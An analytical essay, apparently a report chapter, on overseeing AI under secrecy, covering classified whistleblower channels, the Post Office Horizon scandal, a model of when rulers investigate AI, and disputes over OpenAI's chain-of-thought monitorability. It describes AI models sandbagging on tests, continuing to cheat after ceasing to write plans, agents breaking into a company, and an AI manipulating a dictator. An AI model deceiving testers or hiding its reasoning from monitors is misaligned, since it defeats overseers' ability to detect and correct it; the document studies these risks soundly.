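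An AI model that worked out a weapon design could therefore produce secret information on a company's own computers. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. Congress has not applied the born-secret rule to AI itself. If it did, a university researcher who discovered how to detect deception in a frontier model might commit a crime by telling her students.

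### A report about a deceptive model

Suppose a researcher works for a contractor that tests an AI model for an American intelligence agency. She notices that the model does badly at certain dangerous tasks when its instructions look like a test, but well in ordinary use. She suspects it is deceiving its testers.

She first tells her supervisor, who tells the programme's manager. She may discuss it only with people who are cleared for the programme and need to know, which may exclude the developer's scientists who know most about this kind of behaviour. The manager may decide that the behaviour is a harmless quirk and close the report.

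A 1998 law then lets her take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The law covers serious problems, abuses and violations, but not differences of opinion about policy. A sceptical inspector could treat her complaint as a technical disagreement. His staff are mostly auditors, lawyers and investigators, so he would want an expert's advice, but every expert with clearance may work for the programme. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Donald Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not order their reinstatement.

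If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the committees receive it after three weeks. But the head may not comply. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's conduct didn't meet the law's definition of an "urgent concern". Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but in February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a complaint about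 the director of national intelligence, filed the previous May, had stalled while officials argued about how to share it with Congress. Her office called the complaint baseless.

The researcher can also approach the committees directly if the inspector rejects her complaint or passes it on inaccurately. She must first tell the agency's head, through the inspector, that she plans to do so, and she must follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets.

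The committees can hold closed hearings and cut a programme's funding, but their leaders choose which complaints to pursue. For the most sensitive programmes, the executive may inform only a few senior members. In 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult either. A senator briefed this way about a deceptive AI model would have the same difficulty.

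A 2012 presidential directive and later laws prohibit retaliation against intelligence employees who use these routes, and Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. If the researcher's agency suspends her clearance anyway, she can appeal to inspectors general, including a panel from several agencies. The panel can recommend a remedy, but because of *Egan* and the way Congress wrote these laws, a court will rarely decide whether the suspension was justified. Meanwhile, she can't enter the building or consult the test results that support her case, and her lawyer would need a clearance to hear the classified details.

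Neither these protections nor the newer laws that protect AI company whistleblowers let her give classified evidence to a journalist, a rival developer or an outside scientist. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, told Pentagon investigators and congressional staff about a wasteful surveillance programme, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

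### Frontier AI and the US government in late 2026

Private companies were still developing the leading American models in late 2026, but the government was already using these models for secret work. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other companies on its classified systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran.

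Anthropic was not part of the May agreement. It had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to veto lawful military uses. In February 2026 Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and the next month the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The *Business Today* article *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a California court ruled in August that a related government action was unlawful retaliation, but that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was preparing to replace the company's models within weeks.

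Courts and newspapers could follow that dispute because it concerned contract terms. They would have much more trouble following one about how a model had behaved on a classified network, and the developer might not know how it had behaved either. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts bar the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid a company to keep any data from the government's use of its model. Without that data, the company can't check whether its limits were broken or whether the model showed signs of misalignment.

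The military's version of a model may also differ from the public one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An army has ordinary reasons to want this, since it has little use for a model that won't discuss explosives. But further training can change more than the behaviour it targets, so university tests of the public model may reveal little about the military one. The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to learn of the request. The Act exempts classified documents, which would probably include the military model's test results.

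An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary NSA testing of AI models. Forethought describes what appears to be the same order as giving parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

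Early access is useful because it lets people with secret knowledge test a model before its release. But the NSA also spies on foreign computers, so it sometimes gains by leaving a flaw unfixed. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in 2017. By then someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Attackers used the tool that May to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. An agency that found a hidden way to manipulate a rival country's AI model might also be tempted to keep it secret, even if American companies' models shared the weakness.

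A fully state-run frontier project remained a proposal. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large state programme in which the Energy Department's laboratories train AI on federal scientific data, but its stated aim is scientific discovery. In October 2026 he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead American AI efforts. Gizmodo reported that he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. If the force ran a classified model, an intelligence officer's complaint about it might have to pass through Clayton's office before reaching Congress.

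### Letting reviewers in

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a frontier project secret. A foreign state that steals a model gets years of expensive work for almost nothing. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. His case also shows the limits of secrecy, since he was cleared to see everything he stole. Some test results are also dangerous to publish, since a detailed evaluation of a model's biological weapons skills could serve as instructions.

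Secrecy can help people correct errors. In the B-29 case the Air Force argued that crews would admit mistakes more freely if investigators kept their statements private, and in 1984 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about confidential statements in crash investigations. An engineer may describe her part in an AI incident more honestly if her name will not appear in the newspapers. But investigators can protect a witness without hiding the cause of the accident.

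One way to combine secrecy with oversight is to give security clearances to reviewers who do not work for the project. Federal judges read classified evidence in many criminal cases, under a 1980 law that lets them approve unclassified summaries for the defence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, had full access to the NSA's secret collection of Americans' telephone records. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence, the board reported publicly that the law did not authorise the programme and that the collection had not made a concrete difference in any terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

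Cleared reviewers are still vulnerable if the person they are checking can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump fired the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to open new investigations. Reviewers of a classified AI project would be safer if Congress or a court appointed some of them, and if the project needed a judge's approval to withdraw their clearances. They would also need to test the model themselves and to tell Congress what they found without the project's permission.

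Forethought's suggested supporting measures include letting national-security whistleblowers talk to Congress more freely and helping the Government Accountability Office to audit secret uses of AI. It also wants agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to an outside body. AI systems are easier to audit than officials in one respect, because many write out their reasoning as they work. But in OpenAI's experiment, a model went on cheating after it stopped writing down its plans. Because written reasoning can become misleading in this way, auditors would also need records of what the system did.

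Earlier declassification would also help. The standard limit under Obama's order is 25 years, with exceptions, and the B-29 report stayed secret for 48 years. An AI model may be obsolete within a year. The government could release incident reports a year or two after it retires a model, leaving out anything that would help people attack its current systems. Developers often reuse data and methods from one model to the next, so even a late report might help someone find a fault in a model that is still in use.

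## The Post Office Horizon scandal: an institution that depended on a faulty computer system

Nearly twenty years passed between the first complaints about Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, and a court judgment that it had been unreliable. During that time, courts convicted hundreds of branch managers over money that had never gone missing. This happened even though the Post Office could not classify evidence about Horizon. The state owns the Post Office, but journalists, members of Parliament and courts were free to question the Post Office's claims.

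### False shortfalls

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most British post offices, often alongside a shop. The Post Office began installing the Horizon software in its branches in 1999. A company that became part of Fujitsu built and ran the system, which recorded every transaction. At the end of each four- or five-week accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The subpostmaster counted the cash and had to account for any difference.

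Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £5,000 (including a £2,000 cash delivery) and pays out £3,000. It should hold £12,000. If a fault makes Horizon record the delivery twice, its records show that the branch should hold £14,000, and the manager seems to have lost £2,000. A fault discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 duplicated deliveries in roughly this way.

The Post Office held managers responsible for these shortfalls. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office could bring criminal cases without the police. It did so in England and Wales from 2000 until the autumn of 2013, according to the *Introduction* (2025) to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report.

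About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted across the United Kingdom, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Lower counts, such as the "more than 700" in Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, seem to leave out cases that other prosecutors brought. Some 236 people went to prison, as City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports. The inquiry also considered it a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

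The Post Office insisted that Horizon was "robust", which was nearly true in the sense that most branches balanced most of the time. But a system that is almost always right can still produce many false accusations. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and one account in 1,000 shows a large false shortfall. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft by managers causes another 72, two out of three large shortfalls are false, even though the software is 99.9% accurate. To judge a particular manager, a court needed to know how often a large shortfall came from a fault, and it could not work that out from Horizon's overall accuracy alone.

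### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Before installation began, some Fujitsu employees discovered that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this about the first version, which branches used until 2010. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

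The best evidence came from Fujitsu's own fault records. Mr Justice Fraser examined many of them in his ruling on the managers' civil case, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer, Anne Chambers, wrote that one problem had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. Her colleagues sometimes ruled out a mistake by the manager but still closed the record under a code for manager error. In some records they debated whether to tell the Post Office or the branches. Meanwhile, the Post Office's helpline staff often told managers who rang that nobody else had the problem.

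The Post Office misled the public partly because Fujitsu, its supplier, had misled it. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts from outside the branch. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that his team had done so, and Fraser credited Roll's evidence with finally establishing the truth. Fraser also found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court, and that even then it might not have told the Post Office everything.

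### Second Sight, the courts and a television drama

Alan Bates, who lost his branch in Wales in 2003, was one of the first managers to campaign. In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published his story and six others, and later that year he and other managers formed an alliance. Managers who had each thought they were alone could then compare their shortfalls.

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to review Horizon. The firm's interim report of July 2013 found no evidence so far of system-wide faults, but described two faults that had affected 76 branches. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence that helped to convict managers without telling the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office stopped using the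 engineer as a witness but did not show Clarke's advice to those managers, who learned of it in 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual cases and asked for the prosecution files, which the Post Office would not hand over in full. In March 2015 the Post Office ended the firm's engagement and closed the committee that oversaw its work. Second Sight still delivered a final report that April, which criticised the Post Office for going to court without first finding the cause of a shortfall. The Post Office rejected its conclusions. The review could be independent only while the Post Office allowed it, because the Post Office had chosen the reviewer, controlled the documents and could end the contract.

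A group of 555 managers then sued, with money from outside investors. The first trial, on their contracts, began in November 2018, and the second, on Horizon, began the following March. After Fraser ruled for the managers on their contracts that month, the Post Office asked him to stand down, which delayed the second trial by several weeks. In September 2019, months after that trial had ended, Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 entries from its log of known errors. The Post Office even resorted to arguing that its own internal documents were wrong where they described shortcomings in Horizon, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).

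In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon was not robust and that its replacement was only somewhat better. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He thought the third version, in use since 2017, was much better, but Williams has since said that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified. After seeing a draft of the judgment, the Post Office's lawyers wrote in a *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) that, apart from the finding on the current system, the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, the Law Gazette reported, but most of the money went on the managers' legal costs.

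Judges began to quash convictions in 2020, but progress was slow because each manager had to appeal. In the first week of January 2024, more than ten million people watched an ITV drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Specialist reporters had already published most of what it showed. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* recounts that the outrage it caused led to legislation exonerating those convicted. Parliament passed the legislation that May. Reporters and a judge had already established that the fault was real, but the convictions were cleared quickly only after the drama reached a large audience.

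Williams published his first volume, on the harm to managers and their compensation, in July 2025. He has not yet published his findings on who was to blame, because the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry must first let the people it criticises respond. By late November 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects. By then the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

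### Why the Post Office defended Horizon

In August 2010 a senior finance manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review, warning that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and that any sign of doubt about its own system would halt its prosecutions and raise questions about people already in prison. That year staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes listed the risks of letting people know about it, including that branch managers in ongoing cases could use it to dispute Horizon's data.

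That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a branch manager in Surrey, of theft, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. Each conviction made the next easier to obtain and gave the Post Office another reason to avoid finding faults in Horizon.

Horizon was also hard to replace. Every branch used it, and hundreds of banks, utilities and government departments sold services through it. The Post Office commissioned the 2010 version largely to save money, and according to training notes that Fraser quoted, that version fixed minor flaws only where this cost nothing extra. The Post Office continued to depend on Horizon after losing in court. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* reported that it had again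 put off signing a contract for a new system.

The Post Office even made money from the shortfalls, because managers paid them back. *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by the claimants' solicitors, Freeths, points out that the Post Office noted the profit without asking why its figures did not add up.

Above all, the evidence about Horizon came from Horizon itself. The software produced both the shortfall and the records a manager needed to challenge it, and Fujitsu held the fault logs. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A Post Office investigator found no evidence that Jo Hamilton, a manager in Hampshire, had stolen anything. But she pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame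 Horizon. Guilty pleas like hers then looked like proof that Horizon was right. Judges and juries were free to disagree with the Post Office, but they all relied on the same data, so they were prone to the same mistake.

### A model of the decision to investigate

Imagine a ruler who relies on an AI system and has to decide whether to investigate it. Let *p* be his estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned, *L* his own loss if it is, and *C* the cost of suspending it. He investigates if

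pL > C.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *L* is 100 and *C* is 2. His expected loss, *pL*, is 5, which is more than *C*, so he investigates. If his government comes to depend on the AI and *C* rises to 10, he leaves it running, although it is just as dangerous as before. He also leaves it running if *C* stays at 2 but his officials filter out alarming reports until he thinks *p* is 0.01, because he then expects to lose only 1.

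Delay makes this worse. Suppose *C* starts at 2 and rises by 1 a year as more decisions depend on the system. A ruler whose suspicion stays at 5% would be willing to investigate during the first three years but not afterwards. The Post Office was in a similar position. In 2000 it had few convictions to defend, so an honest review would have done it fairly little harm. By the time Ismay wrote his report, it had hundreds.

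The inequality assumes that an investigation always finds the fault. If it has only a 30% chance, the ruler's expected gain falls to 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5, and he doesn't investigate even at the lower cost. Poor methods for detecting misalignment therefore also weaken the motive to look for it. The model also treats *p* and *C* as independent, but people with a lot to lose from a finding tend to persuade themselves that it is unlikely. A high *C* may therefore lower *p* even if nobody filters the reports, which would make the ruler less likely to investigate than the model implies.

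The Post Office's *C* came mostly from what a review might find, since Second Sight could investigate while every branch stayed open. An AI developer can likewise test a copy of a model while the original keeps working, which avoids the interruption but not the liability for past decisions. A ruler whom no court can hold to account has less liability to fear, though he may not want an army to learn that his AI identified the wrong officers as traitors.

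### An AI that informs the ruler

The model does not specify how the ruler arrives at *p*. If the AI reads the reports and briefs him, his estimate of how far to trust the AI depends partly on what it tells him.

In *Nexus*, Harari imagines an AI security system that wakes a dictator at night to report that his defence minister is about to overthrow him, and asks for permission to kill the minister. If the dictator always believes the system, it controls him, but if he disbelieves a true report, he will be dead by morning. Harari compares him to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for information. Harari thinks an AI could seize power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate one suspicious man instead of many separate institutions.

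No AI is known to have done this to a ruler. The AI would have to be able to deceive its user consistently and have a goal that gave it a reason to. But ordinary errors could leave a ruler in nearly the same position. Suppose ten of his 10,000 officials are plotting a coup, and the AI identifies all ten but also wrongly accuses 1% of the rest, or about 100 innocent people. If the ruler shoots everyone accused, no coup follows, and the AI appears to have been right about all of them.

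Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that AI will inform autocrats well. In "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), they argue that autocrats will be tempted to use machine learning as a substitute for the feedback that elections and a free press give. But the regime's own policies shape the data, so the systems return its assumptions and make them look objective. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60% of their patrols to one of them because they distrust the people there. About 60% of the crimes they record will then be in that district, and software that assigns patrols from those records will keep the same split. The KGB's stations reinforced Moscow's fears in a similar loop during Operation RYaN, but a KGB official could at least have told a colleague about his doubts.

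That essay is an argument, but the political scientist Eddie Yang has supplied some measurements. In "Censorship of Online Encyclopedias" (2021), he and Margaret Roberts trained language software on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which is subject to Chinese censorship, and Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software learned what words mean from the words that appear near them. In the version trained on Baidu Baike, "democracy" had more negative associations. When Yang and Roberts used each version to build a program that rated news headlines as positive or negative, the Baidu Baike one tended to rate headlines mentioning democracy more negatively, though nobody had instructed it to. If a ruler used such a program to gauge public opinion, his own censors would have partly shaped the results.

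In later research on what he calls the "digital dictator's dilemma", Yang argues that repression also makes AI worse at finding critics. Frightened people write much the same things as loyal ones, so software struggles to tell them apart. Gathering more text from the same people doesn't help much, though text from freer societies can. A ruler who controlled speech everywhere would no longer have that text to draw on.

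Yang and Roberts used far simpler software than today's leading models, which learn from text in many languages, so the effect they found may differ in size in those models. Their findings also concern slanted data, but a hidden goal could arise even from good data. The two problems could combine if a system that had learned to treat criticism of the government as noise also sorted complaints about its own behaviour.

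### Security, administration and research

A ruler would probably find AI hardest to suspend when it is used for security. An AI that watches the army for plots can't easily be turned off for a month, because plotters would act during that month. *L* is also very high, since such a system could leave a ruler defenceless or turn him against loyal officers.

In administration, *L* may be close to zero. If an AI wrongly cuts off people's pensions, the pensioners bear the loss and the treasury saves money, as the Post Office did. The Australian government unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare claimants between 2015 and 2019 through its automated "Robodebt" scheme, and officials defended the scheme until the government faced defeat in court. A ruler without courts or elections has little reason of his own to correct such a fault, even if he is certain it exists.

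Reliance on AI for research is already growing. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Staff could take back some of this work if Claude were unavailable, so the figure doesn't measure how much research would be lost. Anthropic also produced the figure itself, using ratings made by its own models. If the trend continues, a developer that suspects its model has a hidden goal will have to slow its research to investigate, perhaps while a rival carries on. It may also have to check code, experiments and newer models that the suspect model helped to produce.

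### A ruler who could lose everything

A ruler whose AI could depose or kill him has a much stronger motive to check it than the Post Office's executives had to check Horizon, which posed no such threat to them. This is a good reason to doubt that he would behave as they did. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, a suspicion of 5% gives an expected loss of 50, and he investigates even when *C* is 10. Many dictators already guard against being overthrown by keeping several security services that spy on one another, and a ruler could do something similar with a second AI that a separate team had built from different data.

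This motive would probably prevail where the danger to him is personal and near, and where he has something to fall back on. An older model, or staff who can still do the work themselves, would keep *C* low. He would also need evidence that doesn't pass through the AI or the people who manage it, ideally evidence he can judge for himself, as Stalin could judge whether the physicists' bomb exploded.

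The motive is much weaker when the loss is years away and may fall on his successor. It also does little to protect anyone else, because a fault that harms only his subjects does not change *L*. With *L* at 1,000 and *C* at 10, he still leaves the AI running if he thinks the risk is below 1%. An AI that writes his daily briefing would only have to persuade him that the risk was, say, one in 200.

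## Safety staff at OpenAI and its rivals: speaking out, being fired and leaving

A ruler will probably have to rely on the people who built his AI for any evidence about it that doesn't come from the AI itself. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned their employers or the public about the systems they work on, and several have lost their jobs or quit. For now, those who leave can usually find work at another AI company.

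Safety staff can complain from within or leave, options that Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway because it could count on public money. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

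### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company. OpenAI had fired two of them, the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety planning that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said managers had reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

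Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May. He complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported it, and Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project.

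In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the company, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed.

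### Why readable reasoning became a dispute

The main dispute at OpenAI in 2026 was about the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes as it works through a hard problem. People can read this text. The model writes it one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of one. It passes the existing text through a stack of layers to produce a token, adds that token to the text and starts again.

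OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Astra can send information from a later layer back to an earlier one before it writes the next token. This design, called *recurrent depth* or looping, lets the model do more work between one token and the next. Suppose a problem takes 100,000 steps through a layer, one after another. Then the number of tokens the model writes while solving it is

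tokens = steps / (layers × loops).

A model with 100 layers and no looping writes 1,000 tokens. If it goes through the layers twice per token, it writes 500, and if it goes through them ten times, it writes 100. Real models don't trade tokens for loops this neatly, but the calculation shows why looping worries people who rely on reading the tokens.

OpenAI's own report on Astra acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought. An independent test found that Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if the next best model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

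OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's computational depth, roughly the number of steps it performs in sequence before each token, was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a 2023 model. This is a fair defence of Astra, but it doesn't settle what happens if later models loop much more. A chain of thought may also never have been a full record of how a model reaches its answer, in which case developers have less to lose. But much of what investigators learned about that summer's AI break-ins came from what the agents had written, and researchers have few practical alternatives to reading such text.

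### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve readable chains of thought. Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all later worked on safety at OpenAI.

The *Wall Street Journal* reconstructed what happened next in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised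 him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI made him its main technical contact for the inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so the two talked regularly. Wang had campaigned for "pacing", or slowing AI development until safety research catches up. She and 1,385 others signed a July petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to the newsletter thezvi.

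On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began to look for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI fired them two days after its president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors.

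The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it thought he had leaked designs. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

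OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In a letter published on 8 October, the three had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking to outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

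### What nobody has proved

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three researchers revealed a secret, and they deny doing so. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. The blog Astral Codex Ten says the accusations now seem to be false, but gives no evidence. No one has shown that OpenAI fired the researchers for their views.

The researchers' suspicion is reasonable. All three had pressed OpenAI on subjects that were embarrassing it, and the reasons they report being given are hard to reconcile. Wang says the only reason she received was her access to the mailbox, but OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with that access. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, also for sharing information with outside researchers.

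But OpenAI had a real leak to investigate. Any security team would worry about staff who exchanged disappearing messages with the suspected leaker on an unapproved app, although Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Supporting a slowdown was probably not an offence in itself, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the July petition's wording. OpenAI may also have legal reasons why it can't say more.

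Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules and punished them more harshly because of who committed them. To find out, an investigator would need the evidence against the three and the files on other employees who made similar mistakes. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions, but nobody can check them now.

Their former colleagues have to decide what to do without knowing who is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would also deny it, so colleagues can learn little from the denial. Suppose an employee would lose $3 million in shares if she were fired. If she thinks talking to an outside evaluator carries a 1% chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $30,000. If the firings raise her estimate to 5%, the expected cost she weighs rises to $150,000, even if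 that estimate is wrong.

The evidence that staff have become quieter is weak. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three wrote in their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that employees were "now unclear on where they stand". These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company. No one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, and frightened employees might not answer one honestly.

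### When the safety problem is also the trade secret

OpenAI has good reason to keep its designs secret. A rival or foreign government that learned how to loop a model's layers efficiently could save months of research. Lawmakers also want tighter security. A Senate bill from September 2026 would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

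In this case, though, the secret design was also the safety problem. Outsiders can't judge whether looping makes a model harder to monitor if no one is allowed to tell them that the model loops. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it agreed to give METR's staff access much like its own employees' but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

In his reply to the critics, Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This gave outsiders a figure relevant to monitoring without explaining how to build the model. Companies could agree to publish this figure for every frontier model, and an evaluator could check it under a confidentiality agreement.

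Clearer rules would also protect honest employees. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company could name the evaluators staff may talk to, list forbidden subjects and provide an approved channel that keeps records. Both an innocent employee and a company with a real complaint would then have evidence.

### Resignations and anonymous warnings

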